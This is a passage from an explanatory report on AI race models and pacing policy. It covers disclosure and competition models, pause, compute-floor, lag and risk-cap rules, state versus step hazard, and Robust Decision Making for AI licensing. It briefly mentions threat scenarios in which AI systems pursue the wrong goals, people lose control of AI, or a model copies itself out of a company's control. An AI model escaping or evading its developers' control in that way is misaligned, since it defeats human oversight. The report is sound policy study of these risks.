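Unequal connections between developers, by contrast, made careless conduct much rarer in simulations. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the same kinds of developers in networks where a few had many rivals and most had few. Grids in which every developer had the same number of rivals made almost no difference. The simulations had between 100 and about 1,000 developers, so the results may apply better to the wider AI industry than to the handful of companies at the front.

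### What developers know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how making AI companies disclose their capabilities could do harm, even though the measure sounds almost harmless.

In the model, each team has a random skill level between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. When μ is small, teams can gain a lot by cutting safety, and when it is large, skill mostly decides the race. All the teams have the same level of enmity, which is how much they mind losing to a rival. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

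For two teams with enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting safety gains a lot (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Skill mostly decides (μ = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |

If teams already know their own skill, making every team's skill public lowers the risk in the upper row and raises it in the lower row. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks when it is weak, so a dangerous winner is likely only if every team is weak. Once skills are public, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind. As μ grows, it becomes rare for all the teams to be weak, but the top two can still easily be close in skill.

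This result assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model. A small lead then improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, so even teams that know they are level have less reason to give up safety for it. In this version, public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. They infer that openness about capabilities probably helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. *Information in risky technology races*, their summary of this work, also warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

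Secrecy also does harm when developers are trying to hold back together. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. But faster detection doesn't always help. A companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that each firm suspects the other might never stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, and an agreement to stop early can collapse. Even faster detection restores the agreement, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice and follow. A government that pays for slightly better monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement to stop early unless it improves monitoring further.

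### How many developers, and how much computing power

Two popular proposals are to limit the computing power that developers can buy and to limit the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the effect of limiting computing power depends on how many developers there are. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives on one side of a critical number of firms and lowers it on the other.

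Below that number, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that extra resources can then make the outcome safer, because firms have room to spend on safety as well as capability. A cap on computing power would take that room away. Above the critical number, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. More resources then make AGI more dangerous, so a cap would help.

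Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, draw a different dividing line, finding that cheaper computing power reduces safety if making more capable systems safe takes enough extra effort. They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can produce very high safety, since a developer far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. This would trouble anyone worried about concentrated power, and it works only if the government picks a developer that uses its lead to improve safety.

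The models differ on how the number of competitors affects safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. In Polborn's earlier model (*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, 2025), players choose how far to push a dangerous activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold, and additional competitors make everyone less reckless. Polborn worked on both models, so the difference comes from their assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought.

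In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing the number of teams can lower or raise the risk. Suppose enmity is again 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill. If μ is 2, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 44% to 19%. If μ is 5, the same reduction raises the risk from 1.3% to 3%, because only weak teams take risks at that value and the most skilled of five teams is less likely to be weak than the most skilled of two.

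*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, to gain the advantage of going first, or too late, because they wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A mandatory waiting period would help with the first problem but could worsen the second.

### When rivals answer a safety rule by speeding up

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how developers might respond to a rule that requires careful work but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. The hazard is the current chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It rises with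 capability and speed, and safety research reduces it. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

A one-month delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%. Waiting accounts for 0.25%, and the better odds the delay gives rivals account for the other 2.5%. A lab that delays alone reduces only its own third of the hazard, so it benefits only if a month's delay by all three labs would lower the total hazard over the whole period by at least about 0.083. If a common rule slows all three together, their odds don't change, and a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

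In Gan's main example, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The 75% is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario. If the chance under racing is 25% instead, the shared rule still lowers it, to about 4%.

Suppose a government makes every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, but doesn't limit the labs' speed. The labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains, and stop serving customers. The risk falls from 75% to only 54%. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. The rule still helps in these examples, but less than its designers would expect.

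Rivals' reactions could turn a policy with serious costs of its own from helpful to harmful by reducing its benefit. In the invented payoff table, the Restrict policy does net harm under widespread misuse once it loses more than a third of its benefit, and rivals' reactions could cause some or all of that loss.

Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord commits the companies to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, such audits can lower the risk without slowing the race.

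Models differ on how rivals respond when one lab slows down by itself. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a believable promise to go slower leads competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may either slow down or speed up. When one lab holds back a little, each rival becomes more likely to win. Extra speed may now gain it more of the prize, but it also has more to lose in a catastrophe. Starting from a level race, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, the rival slows down whatever the size of the prize. With three, the prize has to be more than three times that amount, and with five, more than fifteen times. Otherwise, rivals speed up and cancel part of the benefit of the first lab's slowdown.

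Gan's main example is exactly on the boundary for three labs, where the other two don't respond to a small slowdown by one. If one lab slows all the way to the common rule's pace, the others cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

Openness could unexpectedly reduce racing. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. The invented table gives Open its worst score, −50, where systems are hard to control, but it doesn't account for races. Actual releases come late and leave out much private research, so they would remove only part of the incentive to race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would get the findings too.

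Slowing down lowers the risk in these calculations because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. If they learned nothing, delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even if one rule covered all the labs, the safest choice would be to let them work at full speed.

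## Working out when slowing AI lowers or raises risk

In 2026, several groups proposed slowing AI development. Doing so could lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on where the danger comes from and how much safety researchers can do about it.

### The proposals to pace AI

In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. The following month, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to do this within the United States:

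1. A pause: companies use all their computing power ("compute") to serve customers and none to improve their models.
2. Compute floors: companies must spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
3. A lag: companies may use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least, say, nine months ago.
4. A risk cap: outside assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the government sets a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

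In September, Anthropic's chief executive joined the call for a slowdown with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It argues that extra time would have helped little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation that includes speed limits, but rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

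These proposals would cause quite different delays. Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive speed-up in AI progress by about a year.

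Together, the proposals include a promise to keep danger below a ceiling, such as the 1% a month, and a promise to limit delay so that the United States doesn't fall behind China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. That is longer than the companies' current lead of four to eight months, because much of China's progress comes from copying American work.

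### State hazard and step hazard

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two sources of danger. *State hazard* is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world, so the chance of a catastrophe grows the longer people run the model. *Step hazard* is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. In the simplest version, step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly.

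Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. This adds state hazard, the risk that builds up over time, and leaves step hazard, the risk from taking each step, unchanged. Slowing down lowers total risk only if the extra time makes the systems safer.

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 12 months to get from today's models to much stronger ones, that state hazard is 0.02 a month, and that the steps add another 0.30. The total hazard is then 12 × 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.54, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.54), or about 42%. This is less than 54% because later hazard makes no difference once a catastrophe has happened.

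| Plan | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 42% |
| 24 months, nothing learned | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 54% |
| 24 months, all hazard halved | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 32% |

The slower plan breaks even if the extra time reduces all hazard by 31%, which brings 0.78 back down to 0.54.

That figure depends on the mix of step and state hazard. If all of the 0.54 were step hazard, delay would add no danger, and any improvement in safety would lower the total. If it were all state hazard, taking twice as long would double the total, and researchers would have to halve the hazard to bring it back to 0.54. So two people who agree on the total danger can still disagree about slowing down if one worries about using models and the other about building them.

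During a complete pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. Another month of pause is worthwhile if researchers remove more of the hazard still ahead than the current model adds in that month. At the start of the 12-month plan, the hazard ahead is 0.54 and the current model adds 0.02 a month, so a month of research has to reduce the hazard ahead by at least 3.7% (0.02/0.54). With one month to go, the hazard ahead is only 0.045, so a month of research would have to reduce it by 44%.

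### A model with numbers

Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The paper's model has a single lab that obeys whatever rule the regulator sets, whereas Gan's other model has three labs racing each other. The foreign rival is included only as a limit on how long development can be delayed.

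The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are the same as in the racing model and come from the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about them.

The lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, 50% of it goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Better models speed up research, so capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast. About three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. State hazard and step hazard are equal throughout.

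Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard in every later model. To estimate how quickly, Gan uses another judgment from the same example, that a risk cap could lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan represents the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to get this result, each month of research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

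This is the "fitted" productivity, and the true value could be much lower. If the lab moved all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

### If safety research achieves nothing

In the worst case, safety research has no effect. Gan's compute floors leave 7.7% of compute for capability research, which extends the 18 months to 30. The lab spends longer at every level of capability, and the chance of catastrophe rises 5.4 percentage points, from 75% to about 80%.

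The lag on research models does more harm, raising the chance by 16.8 points to about 92%. It slows the lab most towards the end, when its newest models are far ahead of the old ones it has to use for research. Having the newest model is also most dangerous in those months.

A 12-month pause at the start, however, lowers the risk by 4.7 points even though nobody learns anything. The first model is fairly safe, so waiting with it adds only 0.028 to the total hazard. Compute quadruples during the pause, so the lab then gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which cuts the hazard by 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab's model is by then too dangerous to wait with.

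Moving compute from customers to safety research, while leaving capability research alone, doesn't change the risk in this case. Development takes as long as before, so if the safety research is useless, it wastes compute that customers could have used but adds no danger. A regulator who doubts that safety research works could therefore start with this rule.

If safety research does work, most of these results are much better. At the fitted research productivity, an early 12-month pause that moves the freed compute into safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 20%. Gan also tests the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and the danger, which vary, for instance, how productive the research is and whether the danger continues after the period ends.

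| Rule | Change in risk if safety research achieves nothing | Change across the ten sets of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | +5.4 points | −15 to −71 points |
| Lag on research models | +16.8 points | +12 to −36 points |
| Early 12-month pause | −4.7 points | −21 to −68 points, with freed compute going to safety |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | The lab can never finish | +24 to −74 points |

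These results would split the "hard to control" column of the invented payoff table in two. The +40 for Restrict might be right if safety research is productive, but far too high if it isn't and the restriction works mainly by slowing everyone down.

### Keeping both promises

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example. The limit on delay is 12 months for every level of capability, because a rival could overtake the lab at any of them. Some arithmetic shows when the two promises conflict:

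1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. To bring it under the ceiling, researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. At the fitted productivity, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The lab has 30 months, the 18 it would need at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

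There is enough time if research productivity matches the fitted value. If research is less productive, the work takes proportionally longer, and below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no rule can satisfy both promises.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it assumes that the lab puts everything into safety research for 30 months while also developing its models, which it can't do. Gan therefore looks for a workable plan, in which the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and put the rest into safety. Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Nobody knows whether a workable plan exists for values between 0.57 and 0.69.

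These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. With the same ceiling, the minimum falls from 0.57 to 0.41 if 24 months of delay are permitted, and rises to 0.72 if only six are. The 24-month case may be closer to the truth if *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is right that America's main advantage over China is about nine times as much compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, with the same ceiling and 12 months of delay, the minimum would be about 0.35.

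A larger problem is that safety lessons from early models may not apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises from the bottom of the range to the top, Gan's plan can meet both promises only if productivity is higher than the fitted value.

### What customers lose

Under the 12-month plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan calculates that they lose all the value of the first two years of service but only 13% of that of the first five, because services become far more valuable once the lab has finished. At a productivity of 0.69, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 8%.

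The 13% is probably too low. It is based on compute doubling every six months regardless of the rule, but a lab with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth. Investors or a government would have to cover the cost.

With better evidence about safety research, keeping the promises would sacrifice less value. If a regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than the fitted estimate, the lab could spend seven and a half months on safety research and then give customers 39% of its compute during development. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year value, though still about half of two-year value. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8%, because this plan uses the better evidence to preserve value instead of reducing the risk further.

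### Whether to slow down early or late

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most late in the process, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, pausing immediately is best. A 12-month pause with extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, if the lab then follows its original path without making up the lost time. Later pauses reduce the risk less because less of the danger is still ahead.

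The disagreement is mostly about whether research on weaker models is useful for stronger ones. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. Under these assumptions, the best time to pause is after about nine months, but waiting until then only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

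Pausing too late could do much more harm than pausing too early. In the main scenario, if the lab keeps safety research at its usual share and doesn't gain compute while it waits, a pause raises the risk from about month 16 on. A regulator can't be sure which month of the scenario it is in, since there may be little sign of the fast part of the process until shortly before it begins. Westover (2026) makes a similar point in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, comparing late action to driving at a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

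### Fixing the dates or fixing the danger

Floors, pauses and lags all fix how companies use their compute, which in Gan's model fixes when each level of capability arrives. If safety research turns out to be less productive than expected, the arrival dates stay the same and the risk is higher.

With a ceiling, by contrast, the delay grows if safety research is less productive than expected, because the lab has to slow down whenever it reaches the permitted hazard. Gan's ceiling causes a delay of 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. A government worried about China would probably drop the ceiling long before then. An adaptive speed limit could be a compromise.

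A ceiling on monthly hazard also permits more danger than it seems to, because the risk accumulates. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than full speed. The lab would usually be below the ceiling for much of that time, so the actual risk should be lower. But at half the fitted productivity, Gan finds that the ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 points. A cap on total hazard over the whole period would avoid this problem, but the same limit on delay would still apply.

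A ceiling also requires someone to measure the hazard. Gan assumes that the regulator knows exactly how dangerous each model would be without safety research, and is unsure only about how much the research helps. Westover argues that, in practice, nobody knows how to show convincingly that a potentially dangerous model is safe. Assessors under commercial pressure would probably approve dangerous models, and companies could continue as before with official approval. Westover also points out that a company can do harm without deploying anything, if someone steals its research.

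In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project called a well-run risk cap the ideal but warned that it would be hard to carry out. Westover, writing on the group's blog in November, recommends simpler limits for now, such as a six-month lag on the models that companies use for research or a restriction on compute for AI research. These are easier to check, but in Gan's model a lag does the most harm of any rule if safety research achieves nothing. This result isn't decisive, because Gan's lag is 21 months rather than six and the model leaves out theft and the difficulty of measuring hazard. But it is a reason to prefer compute limits to lags if both are equally easy to enforce, and to require more safety research alongside either.

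Under compute limits, safety and capability research are hard to measure separately, since much safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the work they do with their safety compute, so a company that used it for capability research would have to share the results with its competitors. But companies may then keep their best models and methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

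### Catching up after a pause

Many people worry that a pause leaves a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers can suddenly put to use when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project warns that progress could be very fast if an international agreement collapsed after years of holding compute back.

In Gan's model, an early pause helps even when nobody learns anything, because the same surplus gets the lab through the dangerous levels sooner. This assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. If people make more mistakes when they hurry, an early pause can raise risk instead.

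The illustrative 12-month plan shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the lab first waits six months with an early model whose state hazard is 0.01 a month, and then has enough compute to finish the 12 months of work in six. Waiting adds 0.06, but state hazard during the work falls from 0.24 to 0.12, so the total falls from 0.54 to 0.48. If hurrying makes each step 20% more dangerous, though, step hazard rises from 0.30 to 0.36 and the total is back to 0.54. If it makes each step 50% more dangerous, the total is 0.63, which is higher than without the pause.

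A regulator can reduce this risk by limiting how fast companies speed up after a pause, as Gan's plan does when the lab repeats its original path. The overhang may also be smaller than it looks. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that AI progress attracts money and talent, so a pause could also slow the growth of compute. Companies would then have less catching up to do, but also less of the spare compute that Gan's plan needs for safety research.

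### How much to trust the numbers

Other estimates of the danger are much lower than the 75% in Gan's scenario. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers for similar outcomes were 5 to 10%. These figures don't all describe the same event or period, so they are only roughly comparable. If the danger is lower, slowing down reduces it by fewer percentage points, but the costs to customers stay the same.

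The estimate of safety research's productivity is weaker still, because it comes from a guess about what a risk cap would achieve and from Gan's choice to treat the cap as a pause. It would be better to measure directly how much a research method reduces dangerous behaviour, and whether it still works on the next, stronger model. Such tests could show whether productivity is falling and whether lessons from older models apply to newer ones, though they wouldn't measure the probability of catastrophe.

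Gan's model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, on the grounds that a system still under control at that point could help make its successors safe. If the danger continues, delaying the last stage becomes more valuable, because what researchers learn during the delay protects everyone afterwards.

### What delay costs people now alive

All these calculations include only two harms from delay, lost services and a foreign rival's progress. Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also includes the deaths of people waiting for medicine that advanced AI might provide. It considers only the interests of people now alive.

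The simplest version of the argument would justify a very high risk of extinction. Suppose that advanced AI would reduce everyone's chance of dying to 1 in 1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Someone with 40 years left without AI would live longer on average with it if the chance that it kills everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

But this compares launching AI now with never launching it, and few people who want to slow AI down want it never to arrive. Bostrom's fuller models allow for continuing safety research and for the possibility that people value a tenth century of life less than a first. These changes can favour waiting longer and accepting less risk. Medical progress without advanced AI would also favour waiting, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Critics complain that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such progress is.

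About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points to avoid increasing expected deaths among people now alive. A smaller reduction is enough if the risk is already high, because many of those who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

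The early pause in Gan's scenario easily passes this test because it lowers the risk by more than 50 percentage points. If the full-speed risk is 5%, a year's delay has to remove about a seventh of it, which it might do, but only if the year is used well. The test is too strict in one respect, because new treatments would take years to reach most people. It also gives no weight to future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but comparatively little from a year's delay.

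## Testing policies against many futures

Whether an early pause lowers risk can depend on a single assumption, such as how many more mistakes developers make when they rush afterwards. Most policies depend on dozens of assumptions, and two false ones can together make a policy fail when neither would alone. There are too many combinations to check by hand, so *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), which researchers at RAND began developing in the 1990s, uses a computer to search for the ones that make a policy fail.

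Analysts usually start with a forecast, choose the best policy for it, and then check how much the choice depends on the forecast. In RDM, they start with a proposed policy, as the Boston water planners did, then look for futures in which it fails and use those failures to improve it (Lempert, 2021, *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*). People can take part without first agreeing about the future.

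### The procedure

An RDM analysis repeats five steps:

1. List the uncertainties, the policy levers, the measures of success, and the model that connects them.
2. Run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. A "future" here is one complete set of values for the uncertain inputs.
3. Record the policy's regret in each future, and mark the futures in which it fails.
4. Search for conditions that the failures have in common.
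5. Revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

For a licensing rule, the first step might produce a list like this:

| Part of the analysis | Examples |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | How soon outsiders can match licensed models; how hard advanced systems are to control; whether attackers or defenders adopt AI faster |
| Policy levers | The capability at which a developer needs a licence; whether the rule covers open weights; when it expires |
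| Model | Equations or simulated companies that turn the other entries into results |
| Measures of success | Chance of catastrophe; market concentration; delay to useful products |

It helps to keep the measures of success separate for as long as possible. Lempert repeats a colleague's maxim that "premature aggregation is the root of all evil in decision support". People weigh the measures differently, and combining them into a single score hides that disagreement.

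The invented payoff table uses a single score, so it can be turned into a very small model. Restriction did 30 points of harm in every column, and its benefit at full effectiveness was 0, 45 or 70. Let B be that benefit and e the share of it that enforcement achieves. Restriction then scores eB − 30. Suppose the only alternative is doing nothing, which scores 0. If B is 45 and e is 0.5, restriction scores −7.5, so its regret is 7.5. If B is 70 and e is 0.9, restriction scores 33, so its regret is 0 and the regret of doing nothing is 33.

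With only two inputs, we can see without a computer that restriction does net harm whenever eB is below 30, but such a pattern is much harder to find with 30 inputs.

### Scenario discovery

*Scenario discovery* is a statistical search for a simple description of the futures in which a policy fails. Suppose analysts test a licensing rule in 1,000 futures and it fails in 200, meaning that its regret exceeds a limit they chose beforehand. The search shows that most failures happen when outsiders match licensed models within six months and advanced systems are easy to control. This description fits 180 futures, and the rule fails in 150 of them.

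*Coverage* is the share of all failures that fit the description, here 150 of 200, or 75%. *Density* is the share of futures fitting the description in which the rule fails, here 150 of 180, or 83%. The rule also fails in 50 of the 820 futures that don't fit the description, or 6%.

Adding conditions usually raises density and lowers coverage:

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
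|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders catch up within six months | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| The same, and systems are easy to control | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, and defenders adopt AI faster than attackers | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

An official who wants early warning might prefer the first description, which misses few failures but gives many false alarms. One who wants to write an exception into the law might prefer the third. Lempert adds that a description should be short enough to understand. A list of nine conditions could have excellent coverage and density but be too long to use in a meeting.

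Suppose the analysts then add a clause that ends licensing if outsiders' models come within six months of the licensed ones. When they run the 1,000 futures again, failures among the 180 described futures fall from 150 to 30. The 50 failures elsewhere remain, and 15 new ones appear because the regulator misjudges the gap and lifts the rule too early. The total is now 95, and the analysts can look for what those failures have in common. They might stop when the remaining failures are tolerable, or when each change to the rule causes as many failures as it prevents.

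Lempert describes a real search of this kind for the Sacramento region, whose 2016 transport plan aimed to improve mobility and equity and meet strict greenhouse gas limits by 2035. The analysts fitted a simpler model, which they could run many times, to the regional planning agency's detailed model of travel demand. Whether the plan met all its goals depended mainly on the fuel efficiency of vehicles and on how strongly driving responds to economic growth and to the cost of driving. The agency has little control over any of these, so it would need to monitor them and prepare responses in case they turn out badly.

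### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

An early climate policy study shows the whole procedure. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise clean technology. Economists disagreed, partly because they had different views on how well markets spread new technology and what governments should do.

The study compared four policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy, both together, and neither. The tax rose every year but went back to its starting level if the world economy fell into recession. The subsidy ended for good once the technology had gained enough market share, or if it had gained too little by a deadline.

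The model simulated many producers, each choosing between energy sources with high, medium and low emissions. Producers learned about a new technology by trying it or by asking others who had, and its cost could fall as more of them adopted it. A good technology could therefore fail to spread because each producer was waiting for others to try it first.

The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert took a plausible range for each from economic research, and kept only combinations that reproduced economic growth and energy use over the previous 50 years. They also ruled out futures in which technology spread faster than it ever had. This still left far too many combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick a set of 1,611 futures that was as varied as possible. All of these matched the past, but their emissions in the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a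 factor of ten.

The tax alone and the combination did consistently better than the other two policies. To choose between them, the study compared their regret, measured in lost economic output, across the five inputs most closely tied to emissions. Four of these described obstacles to the spread of technology, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone was better if the obstacles and the damage were both small, and the combination was better otherwise. Adding a subsidy when the tax alone was better lost relatively little output, much less than leaving it out when the combination was better.

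Finally, Robalino and Lempert used a computer to search for counterexamples among the inputs they had not yet examined. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is good evidence about the model, but the model rests on the assumption that later governments would follow the rules for adjusting the tax and the subsidy.

The study showed that supporters of a tax alone must assume that new technology spreads easily and climate change does little damage, though it didn't prove that the combination was best. A similar finding about AI licensing would be very useful.

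### What researchers have done for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of an AI policy, which would use a model to test the policy in thousands of futures and search for the conditions under which it fails. Existing work is mostly scenarios that analysts could test policies against, and proposals to use RDM.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published a set of scenarios in February 2026. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four ways AI could develop:

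- *Progress stalls.* AI does many tasks that take people hours, but it makes unpredictable errors and needs a lot of help.
- *Progress slows.* AI does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and people review its important decisions.
- *Progress continues.* AI does many professional tasks that take people a month, with people setting the direction and the limits.
- *Progress accelerates.* AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own plans, though robots mostly still lag behind.

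Hobbs and colleagues also include eight variants, such as an AI that forgets what it learns and one that works only in digital settings. They give no probabilities because they think the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the scenarios. Their information ends in October 2025. AI has advanced a lot since then, so if progress stalled now, it would stall at a higher level than in their first scenario.

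The four scenarios differ in what AI can do. The effect of licensing also depends on who has the technology and whether people can control it, so an analyst would have to add those details. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, includes more of them. Its five scenarios combine different answers about capability, access, security, adoption, jobs and international cooperation. They leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and ask what would change. A rough reading for strict licensing might look like this:

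| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Probable effect of strict licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and security measures contain most harms | Harmful, because it limits competition and prevents little |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but access is wide and many harms get past security measures | Helpful only if it starts before the models spread |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues, and international standards keep systems mostly secure | Small, because the standards already do most of the work |
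| Transformation Economy | Progress continues, many people lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad | Probably harmful, because it protects the leading companies |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts, some systems pursue the wrong goals, and developers race | Helpful if it slows the race |

In the Open Frontier scenario, progress is slow, but widely available models still do serious harm. The invented payoff table misses this possibility because it treats openness as the best policy when progress is gradual. The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to whether licensing will help, unless we also know how well society can defend itself.

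According to GO-Science, departments across the UK government have used an earlier set of these scenarios to stress-test policies. Such tests are valuable but, like the table above, they can depend entirely on people's judgment of what a policy would do.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (March 2026) recommends RDM as an alternative to planning around disputed forecasts. It also proposes a Scenario Response Registry, for which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

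A registry like this could reveal problems that no company can find by testing its own policy. For example, two companies might each plan to rely on the same cloud provider in an emergency, while the provider plans to shut down. But the paper contains no model runs, and it acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out.

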